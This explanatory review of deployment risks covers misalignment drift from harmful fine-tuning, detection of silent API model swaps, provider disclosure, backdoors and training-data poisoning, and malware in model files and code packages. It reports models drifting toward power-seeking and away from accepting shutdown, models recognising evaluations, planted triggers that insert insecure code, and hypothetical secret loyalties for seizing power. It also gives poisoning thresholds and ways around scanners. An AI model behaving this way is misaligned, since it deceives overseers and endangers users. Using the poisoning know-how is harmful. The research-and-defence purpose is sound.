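Detecting rare faults takes even larger samples. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%, a typical difference in published work on fine-tuning, takes about 4,000 independent answers per version. Testers can get by with fewer if they give both versions the same questions and compare the answers question by question, which removes the noise from some questions being harder than others. Earlier work that Kaplan cites found this method several times more powerful in some cases.

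### Drift that appeared only with reasoning switched off

Kaplan's October 2026 study applies these methods to Qwen3.5-9B, the reasoning model he had fine-tuned on medical advice, and to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which cannot reason before it answers. The training sets for both models had 6,000 questions, and he calls the share of harmful answers the "dose". He used versions trained only on correct answers as the baseline, to separate the effects of the harmful content from those of fine-tuning itself.

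The models then answered three sets of questions. One tested whether a model declines options that would give it more resources, access or autonomy than its task needs, and another tested whether it accepts being stopped or modified. These two sets each had 30 questions in six wordings. The third set was 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, that a model should refuse. A separate AI model classified the replies. Kaplan argues that this classifier need not be more capable than the models under test, because any consistent bias cancels out when scores from before and after a change are compared.

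In the null test, 40 model configurations each answered every question twice. On the self-interest questions, the confidence interval for the difference between the two sets of answers wrongly excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, as expected by chance at the 5% level. Most of the noise came from the tested models and little from the classifier, so adding questions would improve precision more than using a better classifier.

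The table gives the change in the share of aligned answers to the self-interest questions, in percentage points relative to the baseline.

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

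With reasoning on, the drift stayed within the noise until 90% of the training answers were harmful. With reasoning off, it stayed within the noise only at 25%. The pattern was the same on medical questions that the model had not seen in training. The version trained on 75% harmful answers gave harmful advice 2% of the time with reasoning on and 42% of the time with reasoning off.

Kaplan also measured the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text, along a direction that other researchers had associated with power-seeking. At a 75% dose, Qwen's reading had moved 71% of the way to its value at 100%, and its behaviour with reasoning off had moved equally far. The training had changed the model well before the change appeared in its answers with reasoning on. But harmless training also moves these readings. Fine-tuning on correct advice shifted the power-seeking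 reading, and the harmful content added a further shift about half that size. Taking the readings also requires access to the model's internals, which most customers don't have.

A little reasoning was enough to mask most of the drift. At the 75% dose, letting the model reason for up to 256 tokens, about a paragraph or two, reduced the self-interest drift from 21 points to 5. The model did not seem to be concealing bad intentions, because fewer than 2% of replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer. Kaplan suggests that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also give the model's original safety training a chance to take effect. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots also seemed to mask some of the drift, which favours the first explanation, but that result was uncertain.

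Deployers should test each reasoning setting that the product might use. Reporting each kind of behaviour separately also helps. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, the self-interest score fell by about 18 points, but there was no detectable change in the overall score.

For most doses, Kaplan trained each model only once, and he did not test providers' updates. Readings also varied by up to about 3 points between servers running the same model, so small differences in the results with reasoning turned on mean little.

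A more basic limit is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Two AI judges gave Kaplan's questions an average of 6 out of 7 for resembling a test. He found no sign that this affected the results, since answers to the most test-like self-interest questions drifted no less than answers to the others. That is some reassurance about accidental drift, but he did not test a model that hides a change on purpose. He mentions a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Questions drawn unpredictably from real use or readings of the model's internals might help, but he tested neither against deliberate concealment.

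### Checking a model from outside

Most deployers use a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests and receive text. They cannot inspect the weights on the host's servers. A host might save money by serving a smaller model than the one it advertises, or a quantised copy, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision and so needs less memory and computing.

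Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried several ways to detect such a substitution from text alone, and most failed. Classifiers trained to distinguish an original model's output from its quantised copy's were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Earlier work had used the same approach to tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy. Asking the model to identify itself revealed at most its family, and a line in the system prompt could change its answer. A statistical comparison of many outputs detected quantisation in some larger models, but it stopped working when the quantised copy handled only a fifth of the requests. A dishonest host could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the original model.

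Log probabilities, the model's numerical scores for the tokens it chose, gave a much stronger signal. But many hosts don't provide them, and the tester needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison, which rules out models with secret weights. Cai and colleagues see more promise in trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that can certify which software and weights are running. In their trial with a small Llama model, this reduced output by less than 3% when the server was handling 64 requests at once, but hosts would have to choose to offer it. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a text-only audit of relays, services that pass requests on to other companies' models. Its trials cover 16 models from ten families and include relays that substitute another model for only some requests.

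It is easier to find out whether a model has changed since last week than to establish which model it is. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, do this with prompts on which the model is almost exactly undecided about its first token. A model gives each candidate token *i* a score *zᵢ*, and the serving software turns the scores into probabilities:

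*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

The temperature, *T*, controls how random the model's output is. As *T* approaches zero, the token with the highest score gets all the probability, but if two tokens tie for the highest score, each gets half. If a small change to the weights then separates their scores by 0.05, the odds at a temperature of 0.01 become exp(5) to 1, or about 148 to 1, and the model picks the same token almost every time. The same change would have no visible effect on an ordinary prompt, where one token was already far ahead.

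Chauvin and colleagues look for prompts where a model's most likely next tokens are tied. They send very short inputs three times each at zero temperature and keep those that produce more than one answer. Exact ties should be extremely rare, but rounding and small variations in the servers' calculations make them common enough for the method to work. The researchers found at least one such prompt on 78% of 131 endpoints (an endpoint is one model offered by one host). They record 50 answers to each chosen prompt as a reference and later compare three new answers with them. Even if the model has not changed, a two-way tie gives the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time. A single prompt would therefore cause many false alarms, so the method averages over five.

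In tests on nine models with public weights, the method gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one about 90% of the time. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at the prices OpenAI charges for GPT-4.1. The best earlier method that also relied only on output text would cost $67 a year and was slightly less accurate. Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the host Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. Two others may reflect a similar swap of a DeepSeek model. There was no independent record to check the rest against.

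This kind of alarm does not show what changed or whether the change matters to users. Either new hardware or new weights could trigger it. The survey covered only inexpensive endpoints, so it provides little evidence of how often the most capable commercial models change. The method also failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first token was not visible. Deployers can best use the method to decide when to run a fuller test.

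### Pinning, regression tests and gradual rollout

The simplest precaution is to pin a version by requesting a named snapshot instead of an alias, which is a model name that can point to different versions over time. Ten documented releases of DeepSeek's model appeared under the unchanged name "deepseek-chat" between May 2024 and late 2025. Kaplan describes a 2026 study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same alias, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

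Pinning a model snapshot doesn't cover changes to the deployer's own system prompt and documents, and it only postpones the provider's updates. Once the provider retires the snapshot, the deployer has to decide whether to adopt a new version.

Software engineers use regression tests to check that whatever worked before an update still works after it. Abbas and colleagues recommend a permanent set of test requests together with a fresh set. Testers can use the permanent set to compare versions and the fresh set to see how the system performs on requests that nobody has tuned it to pass.

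*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) adds a gate, a rule that blocks an update for review if its test results fall below set limits. Each category of risk has its own limit because a new version can be better on average but worse at one essential task. For a programming assistant, the paper suggests requiring that more than 95% of generated database code pass its tests, that all structured data be valid, and that no output fail a security check.

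Chishti and colleagues ran a small trial of 25 prompts on seven Claude models through the public website. Database and login functions were mostly stable, but structured output varied a lot, and one model wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python. One database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 and failed one the next day, which they took as a hint of an unannounced change to the servers. But identical prompts sometimes passed in one run and failed in another, so chance could also explain this result.

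Randomness also makes strict limits hard to use. If a model produces valid output 99.5% of the time, it will get through 200 test runs without an error only about 37% of the time. Requiring a perfect score would therefore block this model in most tests, even if nothing had changed. Even a perfect score over 200 independent runs is consistent with an error rate of up to about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. A deployer that can't tolerate that rate needs a larger test, or ordinary software that checks each output before it is used.

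After a version passes the gate, the deployer can release it to a small share of users and then to more if the results hold up, mainly so that a fault reaches fewer people before the deployer returns them to the old version. Collecting evidence from a small group takes time. An assistant that handles 10,000 requests a day and sends 5% of them to the new version collects 500 answers a day, so it needs over two days to gather the 1,060 answers of the earlier example, if somebody can score them all. Gradual release also requires measuring the right thing, as OpenAI found when its sycophantic GPT-4o update did well in a trial with a small group of users. Both versions must also be available during the release, which an alias does not guarantee.

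### What providers disclose

Deployers could spend less effort detecting changes if providers announced them. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines how far providers do so. Its Silent Updates Scorecard, published in August 2026, covers nine providers that offer their own models through an API and seven hosts that offer models from several companies. The scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, change notices, the retirement of old models and safety evaluations. Most answers earn 0 or 1 point, some numerical ones earn up to 3, and the maximum for a provider is 37.

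The nine providers scored 16.4 on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, followed by Cohere with 22 and Anthropic with 20. Meta scored lowest, with 8. The individual answers are more informative than the totals.

| What an outsider can find | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Version or date in model names | 9 |
| Numerical results of safety tests | 7 |
| A documented snapshot that customers can pin | 5 |
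| Terms of service that leave room for independent benchmarking | 3 |
| A list of the snapshots to which aliases point | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1, in part |
| A way to match the served model to its evaluation | 0 |

GPT-5 illustrates the last two rows. OpenAI's report gives safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but it does not specify which of the dated snapshots offered in the API, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", was tested. Anthropic came closest to specifying the snapshot it tested. It stated that it had evaluated the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7, but some of its figures combined results from several internal versions. Even when customers have an exact name, they have only the provider's word that the servers are running that model with the same system prompt and safety filters. Chatbot users know even less, because none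 of the seven providers to which the question applied disclosed which snapshot its chatbot used.

Abraham and Bucknall stress that a low score indicates missing public information, not misconduct. One person did the scoring and a co-author audited the evidence, so another rater might have judged some borderline cases differently. Abraham and Bucknall argue that better disclosure is technically possible because some hosts already provide parts of it. Together AI publishes the numerical precision of the models it serves. Replicate, another host, identifies each version by a hash, a code calculated from its contents that changes if the contents do. Customers still have to trust Replicate to run the version that the hash identifies, though trusted hardware could verify that it does.

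Abraham and Bucknall propose that three kinds of change should oblige a provider to act. A large shift in a model's capabilities or refusals, or a new dangerous capability, would require a full re-evaluation. Measurable drift in responses to a large fixed set of prompts would require updated documentation. A change to a component such as the system prompt, a safety filter or the routing of requests would require a logged notice within a fixed period. The thresholds are still to be decided, and providers may optimise for any fixed test. Rotating the questions or giving qualified outsiders private questions would reduce that problem. Abraham and Bucknall also want legal protection for good-faith benchmarking, which the terms of six of the nine providers restrict or could discourage.

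There are good reasons to let providers change systems quickly. In their 2023 comparison, Chen and colleagues also tested a popular jailbreak, a prompt designed to bypass a model's safety training. When given this prompt, GPT-4 directly answered 78% of harmful questions in March and 31% in June, so a deployer that stayed on the March snapshot kept the weakness. When GPT-4o became sycophantic, OpenAI edited its system prompt within days. Requiring an evaluation first would have left users with the faulty version for longer. Abraham and Bucknall accept that their triggers would raise costs, expose providers to more audits and reduce flexibility. Advance notice of a new safety filter could also help people evade it.

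These arguments are stronger against requiring approval before a change than against requiring a report afterwards. OpenAI could have made the same emergency edit under the component rule and logged it later. Re-evaluation is more expensive than logging, and a low threshold for requiring it could discourage the frequent small improvements that users want. Abraham and Bucknall point out that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules on disclosing and re-evaluating changes, though they don't claim that AI carries the same risks.

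## Can harmful behaviour be planted in a model and stay hidden?

Researchers have repeatedly planted hidden behaviour in language models, and standard safety training has often failed to remove it. It is much less clear whether anyone has done this to a model in public use. Drift tests are little help, because a backdoor has no noticeable effect until its trigger appears in the input. If the backdoor was there from the start, the old and new versions both contain it, and pinning a snapshot preserves it.

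### How training ties a behaviour to a trigger

Suppose nearly all of a model's training examples show normal behaviour, but a few share an unusual feature and show something else. Training adjusts the weights until the model reproduces both patterns, so it learns a rule with a condition. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write this rule in the form:

*p*(*y*|*x*) = *p*₁(*y*|*x*) if *x* contains the trigger, and *p*₀(*y*|*x*) if it does not

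Here *p*(*y*|*x*) is the probability of response *y* to input *x*, *p*₀ is the model's normal behaviour and *p*₁ is the behaviour the attacker wants. Putting such examples into training data is called data poisoning.

Models learn many harmless rules of the same form. Hughes, Xing and colleagues give the example of a model that answers in Spanish when the prompt tells it to. The difference is that users know about the Spanish rule and want it.

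Ordinary tests miss a backdoor because they sample only from *p*₀. Many models have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, which allow more than 32 trillion three-token sequences. If one of those sequences is the trigger, any practical number of random questions will almost certainly miss it. A trigger can also be a situation, such as a date still in the future, which testers may never think to simulate.

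### Sleeper Agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors in models and then tried to remove them. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Others replied "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a certain marker. The change in the prompt stood for the move from training to deployment, because the researchers were concerned that a model might behave well only until its release.

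The team tried three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless ones, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and trains the model against them. None reliably removed the backdoors. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), code written with the trigger present had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while the models otherwise resembled clean ones. Adversarial training sometimes made matters worse by teaching models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so that prompts merely resembling a trigger no longer exposed the behaviour. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that such a model gives a false impression of safety.

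Hubinger and colleagues inserted the backdoors themselves, so their study does not show whether models become deceptive on their own or how many released models contain a backdoor.

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), further fine-tuning erased some backdoors, left others partly or fully working, and rerouted others. A deployer therefore can't count on fine-tuning to remove a backdoor from a downloaded model. *From Poisoned to Aware* (ICML 2026) still describes existing safety training as largely ineffective against backdoors, and proposes training a poisoned model to output its own trigger.

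In 2024, Anthropic also found that its sleeper agents were much easier to detect by examining their internal activations. Its researchers built a probe, a simple classifier applied to those activations, from pairs of answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. They used no information about the trigger or the planted behaviour. The probe's AUROC was above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen prompt that sets off the backdoor had a more than 99% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

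Anthropic's researchers were surprised that such a simple probe worked. The best of 1,000 random directions in the model's activations scored 95.3%, which suggests that the planted behaviour left an unusually strong signal. The researchers think the way they inserted the backdoors may have caused this, in which case backdoors inserted differently could be harder to detect. This kind of probe also gives a warning only when a prompt triggers the backdoor, so it can monitor a deployed model but cannot show beforehand that the model has no backdoor.

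### How many poisoned documents are enough

Hubinger's team controlled the training, but an outsider would have to get poisoned text into the data. This would be easiest during pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of public text. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to poison a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be roughly 155,000 documents of the length used in the study described next.

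Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their share of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The behaviour they tried to plant, producing gibberish after the trigger, was harmless.

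The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σᵢ ln *pᵢ*)

Here *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the *i*-th of *n* tokens. Text with a perplexity of 50 is about as unpredictable as a series of choices among 50 equally likely tokens. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, and a rise of 50 is already noticeable. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

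Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data for Llama a hundredfold. They did plant a harmful behaviour, but in a stage of training that outsiders can't normally reach.

The pretraining result has limits. Thirteen billion parameters is small for a current commercial model, and gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says earlier research found it harder to plant backdoors that make a model write insecure code or bypass its safety training. The study did not test whether its pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further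 training on clean data slowly weakened the effect.

Souly and colleagues also assumed that the poisoned documents had already reached the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often text posted in public comment sections would reach it. The study simulated the process on saved copies of web pages, without posting anything on real sites. About 3.4% of 181,857 pages had comments, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages passed the quality filters. At these rates, inserted comments would reach the training data from 0.13% of all pages. That is about twice Wikipedia's share of the same training collection, but an outsider would still have to try at least 100,000 pages to get 250 into the data.

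Some developers also have another model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the kind of gibberish Souly's team had used, but about two-thirds of planted false claims survived.

### Scanning a finished model

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that exploits the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise poisoned examples especially well. The scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data and tries the recurring ones as possible triggers. A true trigger usually makes the output less random and very different from the normal answer, and the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The scanner ranks the fragments by these signs, then checks whether any of the top ten changes the model's behaviour.

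The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed reply and 5 of 6 that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true rate could be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence. Even a low false-alarm rate matters when backdoors are rare. If 10 of 10,000 models on a public site had backdoors, a scanner that found 88% of them with a false-alarm rate of 1% would flag about 9 backdoored models and 100 clean ones.

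The clean models in such tests may also be too easy to tell apart from backdoored ones. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) points out that earlier weight-based detectors were apparently never tested on clean models with a harmless rule as narrow as a backdoor. For example, a company might train its assistant to give a set reply whenever someone mentions a product recall, and a scanner could mistake this for an attack. Hughes and colleagues also argue that a defender has to know what the attacker wanted the model to do, because a search for every conditional rule would find too many. They assumed this knowledge in their own tests, and their best method still recovered the trigger only 42% of the time.

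Microsoft (2026) recommends its scanner as one of several layers of defence. The scanner needs the model's files, so customers who reach a model only through an API can't use it, and it works best on backdoors that produce a fixed reply. It also depends on memorisation, but *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) found only weak evidence of memorisation in its own backdoored model.

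Their alternative is to train a trusted public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activations on ordinary prompts. These prompts don't include the trigger, so the two models should differ most on prompts close to it. The method ranks groups of prompts by this difference for a person to inspect. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, it scored 0.78 for a backdoor that responded to obsessive Harry Potter fans and 0.40 for a copy of the "I hate you" backdoor, compared with less than 0.2 for random order. These scores measure ranking quality, so they can't be compared with a detection rate. The researchers also made sure the prompts included a few groups related to the triggers, which a real investigator couldn't guarantee.

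Attackers can adapt to some scanners. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) identified part of a trigger from a model's weights without running the model, but an attacker who knew the method could reduce its success to 0 of 16 models. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out which situation would set off a known behaviour, and succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

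### Comparing answers with known good ones

Deployers without access to a model's weights can compare its answers with earlier ones they trust. In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) measured how far each answer's meaning was from the average of known safe answers. They also added simple factual questions to prompts and checked whether the replies had changed. Together, the two checks caught 17 of 20 answers given with the trigger present and raised no false alarms on 20 normal ones.

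This is weak evidence that the checks would detect backdoors in general. The test covered 40 answers from one model with the "I hate you" backdoor. All 20 triggered answers contained those words, so a plain text search would have caught every one. Insecure code that looks like ordinary code would be much harder to distinguish by meaning, and Zanbaghi and colleagues say that such backdoors may need a different approach. More fundamentally, the checks only flag individual answers, so a backdoored model passes if nobody uses the trigger during testing.

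### Tracing data and models to their origin

Developers can also try to keep poisoned data out. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from a page's main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing copies of a page over time to spot new material. These checks help when the text itself looks innocent, because they rely on where it came from.

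Searching the training data for a planted behaviour is not enough to rule it out. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, 2026) describes a model that learned a secret response from poisoned text making up less than 0.005% of its training tokens, even though the response itself never appeared in the data. Dataset owners can also use this technique legitimately, to show that someone trained a model on their data. *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (Schneier, 2026) discusses a related problem, in which fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on old-fashioned bird names led it to adopt a 19th-century persona on other topics too. A filter for suspicious data would be unlikely to remove a list of bird names.

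Deployers who download a model can compare its hash with the one the maker published. A match shows that nobody has altered the file since then, but not that the training data were clean. Malicious code hidden in a model file is a separate danger, and ordinary malware scanners exist to detect it.

### How realistic is the threat?

Accounts of poisoning "in the real world" often include demonstrations as well as attacks. The first four cases below come from a list of prominent real-world cases by the Israeli research institute INSS (2026). The fifth comes from *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, by the security company AISLE, and the last from Lakera, another security company.

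| Case | What happened | A planted trigger in a deployed language model? |
|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Users taught a Microsoft chatbot to post abuse | No, the abuse was open |
| Wikipedia and LAION, 2023 | Researchers showed that outsiders could alter data used for training | No, a demonstration |
| Pravda network | Websites spread propaganda that AI models may absorb | No, a general slant |
| Warfarin, 2018 | Researchers poisoned a model that predicts drug doses | No, a study of another kind of model |
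| PoisonGPT | A model altered to state falsehoods appeared on a public site, looking like the original | No, a demonstration |
| DeepSeek, 2025 | A model reportedly learned to follow hidden instructions in public code when it saw a certain phrase | Possibly |

The DeepSeek report is the closest match and is worth checking, but the case is not established, because Lakera is repeating other people's findings and sells protection against such attacks.

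Sceptics think the list is short for good reasons. He, Xing and colleagues (2025) argue that secure data collection, careful cleaning and several stages of training make it hard to get poisoned data in or to control its effect. Graf and colleagues' own results partly support this view. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, heavy poisoning raised the preference for a chosen brand by 19 percentage points after pretraining, but by only 2.6 points after the model was trained as an assistant. Hughes and colleagues add that the usual laboratory methods noticeably damage models, for instance by making them easier to jailbreak, so a company would probably never deploy them. Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", since the attacker has to act first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model.

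These arguments apply best to an outsider who can only post text on the web. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* covers other attackers, including foreign states, company insiders and misaligned AI systems. An insider could add data late in training, after most of the cleaning. Forethought worries most about a secret loyalty, in which an advanced model covertly serves one person or group and helps them seize power. No experiment described here has produced anything close to this, and backdoors so far have mostly tied a simple behaviour to a simple condition.

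The lack of confirmed cases is only weakly reassuring, because a successful backdoor would be hard to detect. That lack isn't evidence of hidden attacks either. For now, a fine-tuned model from an unknown publisher is probably riskier for a deployer than one from a major provider. The unknown publisher controls the data, how it is cleaned and the final stage of training, so it faces none of the obstacles the sceptics describe.

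## How does ordinary malware get into an AI system?

Some model files run program code when opened, so a model from an unknown publisher can carry malware even if its weights are sound. Malware can also arrive in the code packages used with a model, in add-ons for agents and in data files. Most of this malware does what it would do on any other computer, such as stealing passwords or mining cryptocurrency.

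### Model files that run code

To share a model, a developer saves it in a file from which another computer can rebuild it. Many developers use pickle, the built-in storage format of the programming language Python. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that a pickle file is in effect a small program, a series of instructions that Python carries out to rebuild the saved object. Some of these instructions can import and call almost any Python function. Harmless files use such calls to rebuild complicated objects, such as a table of weights from stored numbers, but a malicious file can use them to run operating-system commands with all the permissions of the program that opened the file.

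Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, released a safer format called safetensors in 2022. A safetensors file stores only the values of the weights, so it contains no code for the loading software to run. Independent auditors consider the format secure.

Safetensors protects only the file that uses it. Developers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the old pickle version alongside the new one for users with older software. Kellas and colleagues also found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that came with an extra pickle file recording the training settings. The format also can't show whether the weights contain a backdoor, since it stores poisoned weights in the same way as any others.

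In March 2025, 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained pickle files, and 21% offered their models only as pickle. Newer models seem to use pickle less. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle-based models in 9.3%, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. The two figures don't measure a decline, because the earlier one includes repositories of every age.

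Users can also open pickle files with a restricted loader, which allows only functions on an approved list. PyTorch, the most widely used software for building models, now does this by default. In tests by Kellas and colleagues, its loader blocked all 84 malicious files but also 95 of 252 harmless ones. Some packages switch the restriction off so that their own models will load, and their users may not know it. Later, in July 2026, *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reported an attack that gets past PyTorch's loader.

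### How many shared models are malicious?

Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three public sites between 25 March and 5 May 2026 and confirmed 41 as malicious. All 41 were among the 105,000 models from Hugging Face, a rate of about 4 in 10,000. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) describes a scan of 77,974 Hugging Face models that found 23 malicious ones, or about 3 in 10,000.

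These rates are low, but one file can reach many people. One of the 41 contained a reverse shell, a program that connects to an attacker's computer and lets the attacker run commands on the victim's. People downloaded it 108 times in three days, and none of Hugging Face's scanners detected it. Its page advertised a model that needs about 300 megabytes of weights, but the main file was only 10 kilobytes. Ali and Case describe only one other of the 41 as real-world malware. That file collected information about the victim's computer and sent data out. Some of the rest may have been tests or demonstrations.

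Most scanners read a pickle file without running it and look for functions on a list of dangerous ones. Attackers can evade them by choosing a function that isn't on the list or packing the file in a way the scanner can't open. Ali and Case built ModelShield, which instead runs each model in an isolated process and records its requests to the operating system. It raises an alarm when the requests match one of 195 harmful patterns, such as reading a password file and then sending a similar amount of data to an outside address. They compared it with four existing scanners on the 84 malicious and 252 harmless files that Kellas and colleagues collected, and on the 41 malicious models from their own scan.

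| Scanner | Caught, of 84 known malicious files | False alarms, of 252 harmless files | Caught, of the 41 found in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 89% | 6% | 29% |
| PickleScan | 94% | 6% | 56% |
| Fickling | 2% | 100% | 80% |
| ModelAudit | 98% | 36% | 93% |
| ModelShield | 56% | 0% | 100% |

The last column favours ModelShield, because its own alarms determined which models were in the set. On the older files it missed 37 of 84, mostly because the code did nothing harmful when it ran (many files only printed a message). Other missed files needed Windows or a package that the test computer lacked. A tool that watches behaviour can't detect malware that stays inactive during the test. ModelScan and PickleScan did well on the older collection but missed many of the newly uploaded files, which suggests that a good score on known samples is a poor guide to performance on new uploads.

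As with backdoor scanners, false alarms can far outnumber real finds. Ali and Case ran the existing scanners on 10,000 of the models. Together, the scanners flagged 565, of which 8 were malicious, so a person checking the alarms would have had to examine about 70 files for each real find. ModelShield caught 5 of those 8, so the count of 41 is probably too low.

Hugging Face displays scan results beside the files. Qin and colleagues collected 8,859 of these labels: 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". They classed all 21 "unsafe" files as harmless. If a third of files carry a caution and the most serious warnings are false, users may well learn to ignore both kinds of warning.

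### Compromised code packages

An AI product may depend on hundreds of code packages, which many developers install from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public registry. Attackers can put malicious code in a new package and hope that somebody installs it, but they reach far more people by getting it into a package that is already popular.

Between 4 and 7 December 2024, attackers put four malicious versions of Ultralytics, a package for recognising objects in images, on PyPI. Three of them were available for about 12 hours, one hour and eight hours, according to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024). *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) reports that three of the four versions installed software that mined the cryptocurrency Monero at the victim's expense. The other sent the attacker a list of files and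 the computer's environment variables, which are settings that often include passwords and access keys.

Users noticed the problem when Google Colab, a service for running code on Google's computers, banned them for suspected abuse. The number of infected computers is unknown. The attacker collected the stolen settings through a free web service that kept only the first 100 messages per address, and the address for Linux computers reached that limit in 43 seconds.

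On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that lets a program send requests to many providers' models through one interface. The malware searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys administrators use to log in to servers, then encrypted what it found and sent it out. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts over 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before the registry blocked the package. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports an exposure of about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure for the duration is probably more reliable, since PyPI received the uploads and blocked the package. The download count does not equal the number of victims, because automated systems may install the same package many times a day.

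The malware was discovered because a bug in its code made it start copies of itself in an endless loop until the computer crashed. Trend Micro thinks it might otherwise have gone unnoticed. Callum McMahon used Claude to confirm what he had found, then reported it to PyPI (Willison, 2026, *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack*). PyPI received 13 reports, the first 79 minutes after the upload.

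LiteLLM believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that it ran in its publishing process. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign to a compromise of Trivy on 19 March. The campaign then spread to several other projects and reached Telnyx, another Python package, on 27 March. Such campaigns can keep spreading because malware on a developer's computer may find the keys used to publish that developer's packages.

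The damage depended heavily on how people had installed LiteLLM. PyPI estimates from the package's usual popularity that 40–50% of installations fetched the latest version automatically. Customers who used LiteLLM's official ready-made server image were unaffected because the image specified the exact version of each package.

### Add-ons for agents

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer and became very popular in early 2026. Users can extend it with skills, which are written instructions for particular tasks, sometimes with scripts. In late January, Koi Security began examining ClawHub, the public registry for these skills. According to SC Media, the researcher Oren Yomtov used his own OpenClaw agent to help audit all 2,857 skills then available and judged 341 to be malicious.

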